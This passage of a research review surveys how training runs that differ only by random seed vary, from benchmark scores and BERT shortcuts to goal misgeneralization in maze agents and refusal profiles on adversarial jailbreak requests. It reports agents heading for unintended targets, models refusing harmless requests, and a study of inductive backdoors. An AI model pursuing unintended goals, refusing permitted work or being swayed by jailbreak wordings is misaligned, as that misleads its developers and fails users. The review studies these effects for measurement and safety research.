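The project then looked in the weights for earlier signs of failure. It summarized each checkpoint with statistics such as the average size and spread of the weights, and fitted a hidden Markov model, which sorts a sequence of measurements into a few recurring states. Ordinary runs passed through the states in the same order. The two failing runs entered one state too early and never made the normal transition to the next. These differences appeared long before their benchmark scores fell. The same two runs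 could also be identified using states fitted to the 31-, 70- or 160-million-parameter models.

This doesn't yet give developers a useful early warning, because reliably predicting a run's final performance took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. The method also seems better at detecting failure than at ranking healthy runs. At 410 million parameters, the states explained 99 percent of the variation in final scores, but at 160 million, where no run failed, they explained 3 percent.

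Failed runs make it hard to say how much a recipe varies. Including seeds 3 and 4 makes the 410-million-parameter recipe look erratic, while leaving them out hides that two of ten runs failed. A standard deviation describes the results poorly in either case, as it does when runs fall into two clusters.

### Results at 1 to 7 billion parameters

Madaan and colleagues measured how much benchmark scores varied between ten training runs at 7 billion parameters. The table gives their results for 13 benchmarks, one of them in two formats. Each standard deviation is averaged over the 21 checkpoints. The last column gives the usual 95 percent margin of error for a single model, which reflects the limited number of questions.

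| Benchmark | Questions | Mean final score (%) | Standard deviation between runs (points) | 95% margin for one model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 2,546 | 23.44 | 0.77 | 1.63 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 39.71 | 0.80 | 2.74 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 29.10 | 0.87 | 1.07 |
| COPA | 100 | 78.80 | 2.15 | 8.30 |
| GSM8k | 1,319 | 4.10 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.08 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
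| HumanEval | 164 | 11.89 | 1.11 | 3.98 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 1.52 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| MMLU, standard | 14,042 | 25.86 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| MMLU, cloze | 14,042 | 37.47 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 16.43 | 0.60 | 1.04 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 76.93 | 0.41 | 1.99 |
| SIQA | 1,954 | 46.69 | 0.55 | 2.21 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 42.69 | 0.45 | 0.83 |

Most of the spreads are below one point. Madaan and colleagues conclude that variation between seeds is generally well below the 95 percent margin. But that margin is 1.96 standard errors, while the spread between runs is one standard deviation. If we divide the margins by 1.96, the spread between runs is larger than the standard error on five of the fourteen rows (BIG-Bench Hard, MATH, standard MMLU, Natural Questions and TriviaQA). On those tests, chance in training matters at least as much as the choice of questions. All ten runs saw the data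 in the same order, so the table does not include any extra variation from data order.

Much of the difference in spread between benchmarks could come from how many questions they have. Suppose that two runs differ in correctness on a fraction $d$ of $N$ questions, and that each difference is equally likely to favor either run. The gap between their scores then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/N}$, and the spread among runs is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. With $d=0.09$, this gives a spread of 2.1 points on COPA's 100 questions and 0.21 points on HellaSwag's 10,042. These are almost exactly the measured values, which are the highest and lowest in the table. The same rate of disagreement could therefore produce both spreads, although the average scores are not enough to confirm this.

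Test length doesn't explain all of the spread. The two MMLU formats use the same questions, but the spread is 0.57 points in the standard format and 0.22 in the cloze format. In the standard format, the model answers with a letter, and these models still scored at chance. The cloze format compares the probabilities of the answer texts, and there the models already scored above chance. A model that can't answer the questions might favor one letter throughout the test, in which case its errors would not cancel out across questions.

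Newer studies of pretraining also find small differences in averages. For *Signal and Noise* (2025), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues trained twenty models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied more between these runs also varied more between neighboring checkpoints of a single run. In one 1-billion-parameter run, accuracy on ARC Challenge spanned 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints. Part of any difference between two final checkpoints may therefore depend on when each run stopped, so Heineman and colleagues averaged over the last few checkpoints before comparing seeds.

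*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three 3-billion-parameter models trained by its ordinary recipe with different seeds. The warm-up on artificial data raised these scores by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so any one of the seeds would have shown that it improved the average. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, the three ordinary runs differed by up to 1.6 points. The warm-up changed BLiMP scores by between −0.3 and +0.9 points, so a single seed could have shown either a small harm or a small benefit.

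Fine-tuning can produce a larger spread than pretraining. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the spread between runs was about twice the usual error bar of 3.4 points. The seeds changed only the fine-tuning, which used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The small spreads from pretraining are therefore a poor guide to how much fine-tuned models will differ.

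Runs with similar average losses can also make different predictions on ordinary text. Suppose one run gives the correct next token a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.8. Their losses are 1.61 and 0.22, with a mean of 0.92. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69. If both runs had given 0.5, averaging them would not have reduced the loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* found that combining 300-million-parameter runs did reduce the loss, and that varying only the initial weights or only the data order gave most of the benefit. The runs must therefore have made different predictions, even though their overall losses were nearly equal.

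### Equal scores and unequal shortcuts in BERT

Some of the clearest evidence that models with similar scores can behave differently comes from studies in 2020 and 2021 of BERT models fine-tuned for one task at a time. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT-Large, a 340-million-parameter model, five times with different seeds. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times per task, which gave 100 models for each task.

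One task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another. On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.4 and 84.4 percent. D'Amour and colleagues then gave them stress tests designed to make common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, but "The judge near the lawyer slept" does not imply "The lawyer slept". Other stress tests added spelling errors or irrelevant phrases.

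Accuracy varied far more on most of the stress tests than on the standard test, and a model's standard score was usually a poor guide to its stress-test scores. The rank correlation between the two was 0.07 for the word-overlap shortcut, though it reached about 0.4 for spelling errors. Models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run tended to resemble one another, so pretraining had influenced which shortcuts they used.

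The models also differed in how strongly they associated occupations with gender. In one task, they rated how similar two sentences were, and their ratings correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. D'Amour and colleagues then checked whether the models rated sentences about an occupation as closer to sentences about a man or a woman, and how well this matched the actual share of women in that occupation. That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In a second task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0 and 96.5 percent while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models could be accurate without strong gender associations, so the strength of those associations was not fully determined by the training objective and depended partly on chance.

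They also tested the five pretrained models, without fine-tuning, on StereoSet, which measures whether a model prefers sensible completions to nonsense and whether it prefers stereotyped completions. The combined scores differed by up to 3.35 points. This was more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard in October 2020, even though those six differed in size, architecture and training data. The runs varied more in their preference for stereotypes than in their preference for sensible text, which is close to the pretraining objective.

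The MultiBERTs, which use the smaller BERT-Base, showed the same pattern. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each run five times on every task in GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests. On most tasks, the original BERT's score fell between the lowest and highest of the 25 runs. The original beat all of them at recognizing duplicate questions, but did worse than the MultiBERTs on SQuAD, where a model finds the answer to a question in a passage. On SQuAD 2.0, the MultiBERTs procedure was better by an estimated 1.9 to 2.9 points. Longer training explains at least part of this difference, because versions trained for only one million steps matched the original on SQuAD.

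Sellam and colleagues also counted how often two fine-tuned models gave the same answer. On ordinary inference questions, models from the same pretraining run agreed 93.6 percent of the time and models from different runs 90.1 percent. On word-overlap questions where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, these figures fell to 88.3 and 81.9 percent. Accuracy on those questions varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

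### When a spread in bias scores reflects a real difference

The PolyPythias also differ in their gender bias scores, but van der Wal and colleagues do not conclude that some seeds produce more biased models. They used three tests, each of which compares the probabilities a model gives to alternative wordings. Part of BLiMP checks grammatical gender, for example whether "Mary hurt herself" is more probable than "Mary hurt himself". CrowS-Pairs counts how often the more stereotyped of two similar sentences is more probable. Simple Co-occurrence Bias counts how often words such as "man" are more probable than words such as "woman" in simple templates.

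The models began to learn grammatical gender between steps 100 and 1,000, and at about the same time they shifted suddenly toward male words. The CrowS-Pairs score rose around then too, but less sharply. Scores on the bias measures varied widely from seed to seed. Van der Wal and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that this variation reflects unreliable measures rather than real differences in bias, since some bias tests are short or contain badly made items.

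A model's score on a small test can vary widely from run to run. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine fixed models 20 times each on mathematics tests, changing only the random choices made while the models wrote their answers. The standard deviations of the scores ranged from 5 to 15 points, and the variation was most severe on two tests with only 30 and 40 questions.

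The PolyPythias' bias scores do not have that source of noise, because they come from comparing the probabilities of fixed texts. Testing the same checkpoint again gives essentially the same score. A difference between two seeds is therefore real for those sentences, but it may not hold for others. Suppose two runs are equally biased overall but disagree on 30 percent of 300 sentence pairs, with each disagreement equally likely to go either way. The gap between their scores would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.3/300}$, or about 3 percentage points. A gap of 5 points would not be surprising, and the other run could easily score as more biased on a new set of 300 pairs.

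A disposition such as bias should carry over to new items of the same kind. Researchers can check this by splitting a test in half and seeing whether the runs that score high on one half also score high on the other. If they don't, the spread between runs is weak evidence of differences in bias. A high correlation would show only that the test measures something stable, and if the items are badly made, that could be something other than bias.

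Most of the BERT stress tests came in two versions based on different genres of text, which allows a similar check. Across D'Amour and colleagues' 100 models, accuracy on the two versions had a rank correlation of 0.8 for both the spelling-error test and the antonym test, so the models really did differ in how they handled misspellings and antonyms. The correlation was only 0.3 for a test that made one sentence much longer than the other, so a model that did well on one version of that test was not especially likely to do well on the other version.

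## Abilities and goals that only some runs acquire

On most benchmarks, two runs of one recipe answer many unrelated questions differently, and the differences largely cancel in the average score. They can't cancel when every question depends on the same ability and a run either has it or lacks it. The runs' scores then fall into a high and a low cluster.

If 30 percent of a recipe's runs score 80 on some test and the rest score 10, the mean is $0.3\times80+0.7\times10=31$, but no run scores near 31. A researcher who trains three runs has a $0.7^3\approx34$ percent chance that all three score 10, and would then probably conclude that the recipe doesn't teach the ability. Comparisons between settings are also unreliable. If someone trains one run, changes a setting that has no effect and trains another, the two scores have a $2\times0.3\times0.7=42$ percent chance of differing by 70 points.

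### Sudden jumps and gradually changing odds

Some abilities seem to be missing from small language models and then appear suddenly in larger ones. Some researchers think a model can learn such an "emergent" ability only above a certain size, while others think all-or-nothing scoring makes gradual progress look sudden. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) propose that the jump is real in each run, but that the size at which it happens depends partly on chance.

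The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks, using 200 seeds at each model size for addition and 250 for counting. The addition models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. The counting models were trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on sequences of 60. A model that has learned a general method should also solve the longer problems.

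At many sizes, the models' scores on long additions formed two clusters. Researchers usually plot ability against size with one model per size, so the curve looks smooth where neighboring models come from the same cluster and jumps where the smaller model comes from the low cluster and the larger from the high one. Zhao and colleagues found that, on the same task, some seeds produced nearly straight curves and others produced sharp jumps.

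The share of runs that scored above 20 percent mostly rose gradually with size, as did the average score of those runs. The most common score still jumped, but a small rise in the chance of success between two sizes, such as from 45 to 55 percent, would be enough to cause that. Highly successful addition runs were an exception to the gradual trend, appearing abruptly when the models reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues take this to be the minimum capacity for the task. It is well below the size at which most runs succeed, so a researcher with one run per size would probably overestimate it.

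On counting tasks, the average accuracy of four-layer models fell and then recovered as the models became wider. The average among runs that scored above 50 percent kept improving, so the dip occurred because a smaller share of runs passed that threshold.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for clusters in Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. To avoid pretraining a model 80 times, they made 80 copies of a pretrained one, gave each copy new random weights in its last attention layer and output layer, and trained it further. The training text mixed news articles with practice questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When MMLU made up 5 percent of the text, most copies of the 500-million-parameter model scored near zero on the exam. When it made up 10 percent, the copies split into one cluster with scores near zero and another with scores of 25 percent or more. When it made up more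 than 20 percent, all 80 scored around 25 percent or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached that score when MMLU made up only 10 percent of the text.

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25 percent. The two clusters therefore differed mainly in whether the copies had relearned to answer in the required format. Only the copies that scored above 25 percent had also recovered some knowledge.

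### Why continuous scores did not remove the clusters

All-or-nothing scoring can turn a small difference between runs into a large one. A run that gets each digit right with probability 0.90 gets 40 digits in a row right about 1.5 percent of the time, while a run with a probability of 0.99 per digit does so about 67 percent of the time. When runs cluster at different accuracies, the clusters could therefore be an artifact of the scoring.

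To test this, Zhao and colleagues scored the addition models by their loss, which changes smoothly as a model's probabilities change. For each problem $x$ in the test set $X$, they took the largest loss $L_i(x)$ on any token $i$ of the sequence, then averaged over problems:

$$E=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\max_i L_i(x)$$

They used the largest loss because a failing model may get nearly every digit right, and an average over digits would hide its mistake. On this measure, the two runs in the example above would score 0.11 and 0.01, which are close compared with the score of at least 4.6 for a run that gives some correct digit a probability of 0.01. The real runs still formed clusters. Since a continuous measure removes the gaps that the scoring rule creates, the remaining gap reflects a difference in the models' predictions. The clusters were less distinct for counting, where the failing runs'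 losses were more spread out.

The Qwen2.5 runs also formed clusters when scored by their loss on MMLU. Zhao and colleagues checked this with *Hartigan's dip test*, which finds the single-peaked distribution closest to the data and measures the largest remaining gap between them:

$$D=\min_{G\ \text{single-peaked}}\ \max_x\left|F_n(x)-G(x)\right|$$

Here $F_n(x)$ is the share of runs with a score of $x$ or less, and $G(x)$ is the same share under the single-peaked distribution. If the true distribution had one peak, a dip as large as the one observed for the 500-million-parameter model with 10 percent MMLU data would occur less than once in a thousand times. The test doesn't measure the number of clusters, and some low-scoring runs with similar accuracy formed separate clusters when compared by loss. Training loss, by contrast, had a single smooth peak across 80 seeds, so a developer who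 tracked only training loss would not have noticed the split.

### Attention patterns that some runs find late or never

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, investigated why only some of the PolyPythias runs acquire certain abilities. They gave each model a prompt with one right continuation, such as a list of numbers followed by the same list without its last number. They counted a run as having the ability if its final checkpoint ranked the right token first. All ten runs passed this repetition test at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did.

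The successful runs acquired the ability at different points in training, and larger models did so earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighboring checkpoints. Most of these checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the rise could have taken hundreds of steps. Some runs that lacked the ability at the last step might have acquired it with more training.

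The rise coincided with a change in attention. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much information the model takes from it. In one run, two heads spread their weights almost evenly before the rise. Afterwards, one concentrated on the previous token and the other on the token to be copied.

To test whether such changes caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues copied attention weights from the checkpoint just after the rise into the one just before it. Copying the weights of 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier checkpoint could already do most of the remaining computation. They had chosen those heads for their large effect on the same prompt, which makes a positive result more likely. But when they repeated the selection with other repetition prompts, the sets of heads overlapped nearly five times as much as random sets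 would, averaged over seven of the 410-million-parameter runs.

In separate experiments on artificial tasks, models with more heads learned better, perhaps because each head has an independent chance of learning a useful pattern. If that chance were 5 percent, a model with 8 heads would succeed $1-0.95^8\approx34$ percent of the time and one with 32 heads about 81 percent. The real process is more complicated, because several heads have to learn patterns that work together. But even in this simple version, the chance of success rises smoothly with size, while each run either succeeds or fails.

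### Different rules from the same examples

A run can also fail a test because it learned a different rule that fits the training data equally well. To turn "The cat does see the birds that do sing" into a question, a model could move to the front either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules give "Does the cat see the birds that do sing?" But they produce different questions from "The cat that doesn't sleep does purr", where moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't the cat that sleep does purr?"

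Zhao and colleagues trained 80 small models for each version of this task. The question examples all fit both rules, but the training data also included statements to copy, some with an embedded clause that favors the correct rule. When 10 percent of the statements had such a clause, some runs scored 0 percent on sentences that distinguish the rules, and others scored 80 to 100 percent. Even when all the statements favored the correct rule, some runs learned the wrong one.

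Scores varied more between runs of the larger models. When 90 percent of the statements were helpful, three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70 percent, while most six-layer models scored 100 percent and some scored 0. The larger models applied their rules more consistently, so runs that had learned different rules differed more in their scores.

How much runs differ also depends on the variety of the training data. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found that models memorized individual sentence patterns when the data contained few distinct structures and learned stable rules when it contained many. With an intermediate number of structures, behavior differed between seeds and fluctuated within individual runs during training.

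Runs can differ in this way on natural text too. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. They varied only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the standard test, and any two models gave the same answer 93.1 percent of the time on average. They then tested the models on sentence pairs where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer and guessing would score 50 percent.

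| Type of pair | Example of a false inference | Lowest (%) | Mean (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The nurse thanked the pilot → The pilot thanked the nurse | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Prepositional phrase | The nurse behind the pilot saw the chef → The chef saw the pilot | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Relative clause | The nurse called the pilot who the chef saw → The pilot called the chef | 9 | 33 | 67 |
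| Conjunction | The nurse saw the pilot and the chef → The pilot saw the chef | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| Passive | The nurse was thanked by the pilot → The nurse thanked the pilot | 0 | 1 | 4 |

These scores vary widely and don't form two clear clusters. Even the best model got a third of the swapped sentences wrong, so the runs seem to differ in how much they rely on word overlap. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis by Juneja and colleagues that nevertheless found two groups. The models that did relatively well on these pairs and those that failed badly lay in separate basins of the training loss.

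All 100 models failed on passives. Because they all started from the same pretrained BERT, the failure could come from either the recipe or an accident of that one pretraining run.

Chance in pretraining can determine what a model is later able to learn. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities, then fine-tuned them to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. Each fine-tuning example used four cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the test mixed the two groups. Although the pretraining losses were within 5 percent of one another, accuracy on the test ranged from 7 to 50 percent. Only 15 runs reached 30 percent, and 216 showed no clear sign of generalizing.

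A developer could not have picked out the 15 good runs by their loss, since only two of them were among the 27 runs with the lowest loss. Repeating the fine-tuning with new seeds usually changed the result much less than changing the pretraining seed did. The difference lay in how the models represented the cities internally. When Yang and Park pulled two poor runs' representations toward those of a good run, accuracy rose to 27 and 28 percent. Training the poor runs to match the good run's outputs did not help.

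### Agents that pursue different targets

Runs can also differ in the goals they pursue. Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent still navigates competently but heads for something its designer did not intend. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in simpler mazes. The seed determined each agent's initial weights and training mazes. They then tested each agent in 1,000 new mazes, each containing a yellow gem and a line of another color.

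During training, the target was always a yellow line, so the rewards could not be used to tell whether an agent relied on color or shape. When the line was red instead, most agents went to the gem. When it was green, many of the same agents went to the line while others still chose the gem, and most of them remained competent.

The runs seem to have differed mainly because of how the images encode color, not because some had learned a shape and others a color. An agent receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. In the green channel, a green line looks just like the yellow line from training, while the gem has a different shape. In the red channel, only the gem stands out. Either channel was enough to find the target in training, so which one an agent came to rely on was arbitrary. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100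 agents on plain black backgrounds and tested them on a red line against a green one, the agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference.

This doesn't explain everything. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape. Agents trained on a red line, which appears in only one channel on a black background, should all have used that channel. But they split roughly evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why.

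They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line and searched the results for unusual behavior. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Its preference was too consistent over 1,000 mazes to be sampling noise, although a search through so many measurements is bound to turn up some oddities. If an outcome has a one-in-512 chance of appearing in each run, a study of ten runs would miss it about 98 percent of the time.

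The recipe may still determine much of what such agents pursue. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to seek one colored shape or two in succession, then offered them pairs of objects, most of which they had never seen in training. They fitted a score to each object for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90 percent of held-out pairs. They also built a model that predicts these choices from an agent's training history, even for kinds of history they had not used to fit it. But they trained each agent with only one seed, so their results don't show how much a new seed would change its preferences.

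### How far the results extend to large models

Most of these experiments used tasks that deliberately leave the right rule ambiguous. A large pretraining corpus contains many sentences that distinguish the two rules for forming questions, so a large language model is unlikely to learn the wrong one. Larger models also succeeded more reliably at addition and on the repetition test. Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that their mazes may be too simple for agents to learn anything general, and that real images rarely contain pure single-channel colors.

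Making one ability reliable across runs doesn't make harder ones reliable. If the chance of learning an ability rises gradually with model size, then at any size there may be abilities that only some runs of the same recipe acquire. Post-training also uses far less data than pretraining, and a few thousand examples of good behavior could easily fit several different rules.

Direct evidence from larger models is limited. Yang and Park fine-tuned the Pythia runs on facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that require combining two facts. Accuracy ranged from 21 to 32 percent across seeds at 160 million parameters and from 30 to 54 percent at 410 million. Two of the runs at the larger size had loss spikes, which may partly explain the wider range. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a much larger model,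 OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model learned a general rule with some fine-tuning seeds but not with others, and the training loss showed no corresponding change when a run succeeded.

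## How data, pretraining run and post-training seed shape refusals

A chatbot learns to refuse harmful requests mainly in post-training, so one might expect two base models from the same recipe to refuse the same requests after identical post-training. Testing this requires several complete pretraining runs of one recipe, but earlier studies of refusals changed only a seed used later in training or the data at the end of a single pretraining run.

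Chang, Kuo and colleagues made the full comparison in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* and found that two pretraining runs of the same recipe lead to noticeably different refusals. The choice of pretraining text added little to these differences but did affect how often a model refuses overall.

### 150 models from 75 pretraining runs

The base models come from *DataDecide*, which trained three 1-billion-parameter models on each of 25 corpora and kept the rest of the recipe the same. Each run covered 100 billion tokens, and its seed set the initial weights and the data order. On most benchmark tasks, accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points between runs for some corpora.

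Chang and colleagues post-trained each of the 75 base models twice, using the SFT and DPO stages of the procedure Ai2 published for OLMo 2 1B. The SFT stage used 866,138 examples, about 13 percent of them about safety. They left out the final RL stages, which add no safety data. The two post-training seeds changed only the order of the examples. The design is nested, with three pretraining runs per corpus and two post-trained models per pretraining run.

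Every model then gave 20 sampled answers to each of 3,212 adversarial requests, which are harmful requests worded to make a refusal less likely. An automatic judge, a classifier called WildGuard, labeled each answer as a refusal or not. This gave each model a *refusal profile*, a list of its refusal rates on the 3,212 requests. (The paper uses non-refusal rates, which have the same correlations.)

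One answer per request would not have been enough, because the same model can refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on another. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four fixed models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Across 20 attempts with different sampling settings, the verdict changed at least once on 18 to 28 percent of the prompts, depending on the model. The "seed" here controls only how the model samples its words, so these changes involved no retraining. Even with greedy decoding, 5 to 12 percent of the verdicts changed across five attempts, probably because of rounding differences and inconsistent labels from the judge.

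### Correcting a correlation for sampling noise

Even with 20 answers, a measured refusal rate differs a little from the model's true rate, so two identical models would have slightly different profiles, and the correlation between those profiles would be below 1.

Suppose that a model's measured rate on a request is $X=T+e$, where $T$ is the true rate and $e$ is sampling noise. The noise makes each profile more variable, but it is independent from model to model and so doesn't change their covariance. A profile's *reliability* is the share of its variance that comes from true rates, $\rho=\mathrm{Var}(T)/\mathrm{Var}(X)$. For models $a$ and $b$, sampling noise shrinks the true correlation by a factor of $\sqrt{\rho_a\rho_b}$, so dividing the measured correlation $r$ by that factor recovers it:

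$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

To estimate a model's reliability, Chang and colleagues computed one profile from its odd-numbered answers and another from its even-numbered answers, then correlated the two. Each profile uses only ten answers, so it is noisier than one based on all 20. The Spearman–Brown formula, $\rho=2h/(1+h)$, corrects for this by converting the correlation $h$ between the halves into the reliability of the full set.

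Among twelve models that share one corpus, same-base pairs had a measured correlation of 0.930 and same-recipe pairs had one of 0.767. If the halves correlate at 0.896 for both models in a pair, each model has a reliability of $2\times0.896/1.896\approx0.945$. Dividing by this reliability raises the correlations to $0.930/0.945\approx0.984$ for same-base pairs and about 0.812 for same-recipe pairs, which are close to the real values. Sampling noise therefore explains most of the apparent disagreement within same-base pairs but only a small part of it within same-recipe pairs.

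Chang and colleagues also repeated the post-training of those twelve models from the same bases with the same seeds, changing only how they divided part of the work among processors. The old and new versions had practically the same refusal profiles, with a corrected correlation of 0.9999, which supports the correction.

### Which requests a model refuses

Among the 150 models, agreement fell sharply when the pretraining run changed and only slightly more when the corpus changed too.

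| Pair of models | What differs | Number of pairs | Mean corrected correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-base | Post-training seed | 75 | 0.984 | 0.982–0.985 |
| Same-recipe | Pretraining run | 300 | 0.811 | 0.804–0.817 |
| Cross-recipe | Pretraining run and corpus | 10,800 | 0.779 | 0.766–0.788 |

Having different base models lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also having different corpora lowered it by another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 corpora. Before the experiment, Chang and colleagues predicted that the corpus would matter at least as much as the pretraining seed.

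A correlation of 0.811 still indicates considerable agreement. Complete reversals, in which one model refuses a request at least 90 percent of the time and the other at most 10 percent, were rare. They occurred on about 0.2 percent of requests in same-recipe pairs, or roughly seven of the 3,212. They occurred only once in 240,825 comparisons in same-base pairs.

Much of the agreement arises because some requests are harder to refuse than others for every model. To remove this shared part, Chang and colleagues used 1,212 prompts, each combining one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 wordings. For every model, they estimated the average effect of each request and each wording and subtracted both. The remainder shows how the model responds to particular combinations. The correlation between two models' remainders was 0.946 for same-base pairs, 0.421 for same-recipe pairs and 0.365 for cross-recipe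 pairs. Two runs of one recipe therefore agree much less on individual combinations than their overall correlation suggests.

The profiles were distinctive enough to identify the pretraining run. For each model post-trained with one seed, Chang and colleagues looked for the most similar profile among 75 models post-trained with the other seed, one from each pretraining run. The best match came from the same pretraining run every time, and 98 percent of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen requests. They were less successful at identifying the corpus of a new run, getting 24 of 50 cases right, though guessing would get only about two.

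Changing the corpus had a small effect partly because many of the corpora in *DataDecide* are filtered or mixed versions of the same web collections. The effect was larger for models trained on one corpus, made from the 3 percent of documents that a classifier rated most educational. For these models, changing the corpus lowered the correlation by another 0.146, nearly as much as changing the pretraining run did. More unusual pretraining data could therefore have a much larger effect than the average in *DataDecide*.

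Part of the difference between runs lies in how strongly an internal signal responds to each request. Chang and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates harmful instructions from harmless ones. For pairs of models from different runs, they then set one model's activity along its own direction to match the strength of the other's response to each request. Such pairs usually agree less than pairs that share a base model, and the change closed about half of that gap. When they assigned the same values to the wrong requests, agreement fell. They tried this on only one corpus, and it had almost no average effect at another layer and token position.

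### How often a model refuses

These correlations don't measure how often a model refuses overall. If one model refused every request ten percentage points more often than another, their profiles would still correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues therefore averaged each model's refusal rates over all requests and split the variance of these averages among the corpus, the pretraining run and the post-training seed. They repeated the analysis with a second automatic judge, Qwen3Guard, and with harmless requests, where a refusal is a mistake.

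| Source of variation | Adversarial requests, share (95% interval) | Adversarial requests, second judge | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 49% (12–70%) | 23% | 12% |
| Pretraining run | 32% (16–59%) | 49% | 72% |
| Post-training seed | 19% (11–37%) | 28% | 16% |

In the main analysis, which corrects for the first judge's errors, the corpus has the largest share, but the intervals are so wide that the pretraining run could easily matter more. With the second judge, the pretraining run has a larger share than the corpus. The evidence is clearer for harmless requests, where the interval for the pretraining run (50 to 89 percent) is entirely above the interval for the corpus (0 to 30 percent). A model's tendency to refuse requests it should answer therefore seems to depend heavily on chance in pretraining.

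The differences between models are modest in absolute terms. By the first judge's labels, the average rate had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points between corpora, 2.7 between pretraining runs of one corpus and 2.1 between post-training seeds. With one model per corpus, chance in the two training stages gives a standard error of about 3.4 points, which is about as large as the standard deviation between corpora. When Chang and colleagues compared two corpora using one model from each, 23 percent of the comparisons ranked the corpora in the opposite order from the six-model averages. Using three pretraining runs with one post-training seed each would reduce the standard error to about 2 points.

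### Pretraining again from the same seed

Same-base pairs share both a pretraining seed and the final pretrained weights, so the comparisons so far can't show which of these makes them agree. To find out, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the *DataDecide* models twice more from its original seed, with identical initial weights and data order. Each rerun took about four days on eight H200 graphics processors.

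Models built on these three runs had a mean corrected correlation of 0.844. For the same corpus, same-recipe pairs averaged 0.814 and same-base pairs averaged 0.985. Reusing the seed therefore raised the correlation by only about a sixth of the difference between those two averages.

Small numerical differences between processors seem to be enough to cause this. In a test of three runs from the same seed, nearly all the groups of weights differed after one step, though only by a few parts in a million. After 100 steps, the distance between two runs had grown to about 2 percent of the size of the weights. By the end of pretraining, the first rerun was 94 percent as far from the original as a run from a different seed would be. Such divergence is to be expected given the early sensitivity that Kwok and colleagues found in image classifiers.

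Even the small advantage of sharing a seed is uncertain. The released runs of this corpus have different seeds, and agreement between pairs of them ranged from 0.793 to 0.833. On harmless requests, same-seed pairs agreed slightly less than same-recipe pairs, with a correlation of 0.819 compared with 0.851. All these reruns copy one original run, so the results could partly reflect that run's peculiarities.

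Two partial reruns separated the effects of initial weights and data order. One used the initial weights of the first released run and the data order of the second, and the other did the reverse. The mean correlation was 0.822 for models that shared only initial weights, 0.822 for those that shared only data order and 0.823 for those that shared neither. These averages come from four base models, and the correlations for individual pairs of bases ranged from 0.793 to 0.851, so the comparison could have missed an effect of a few hundredths.

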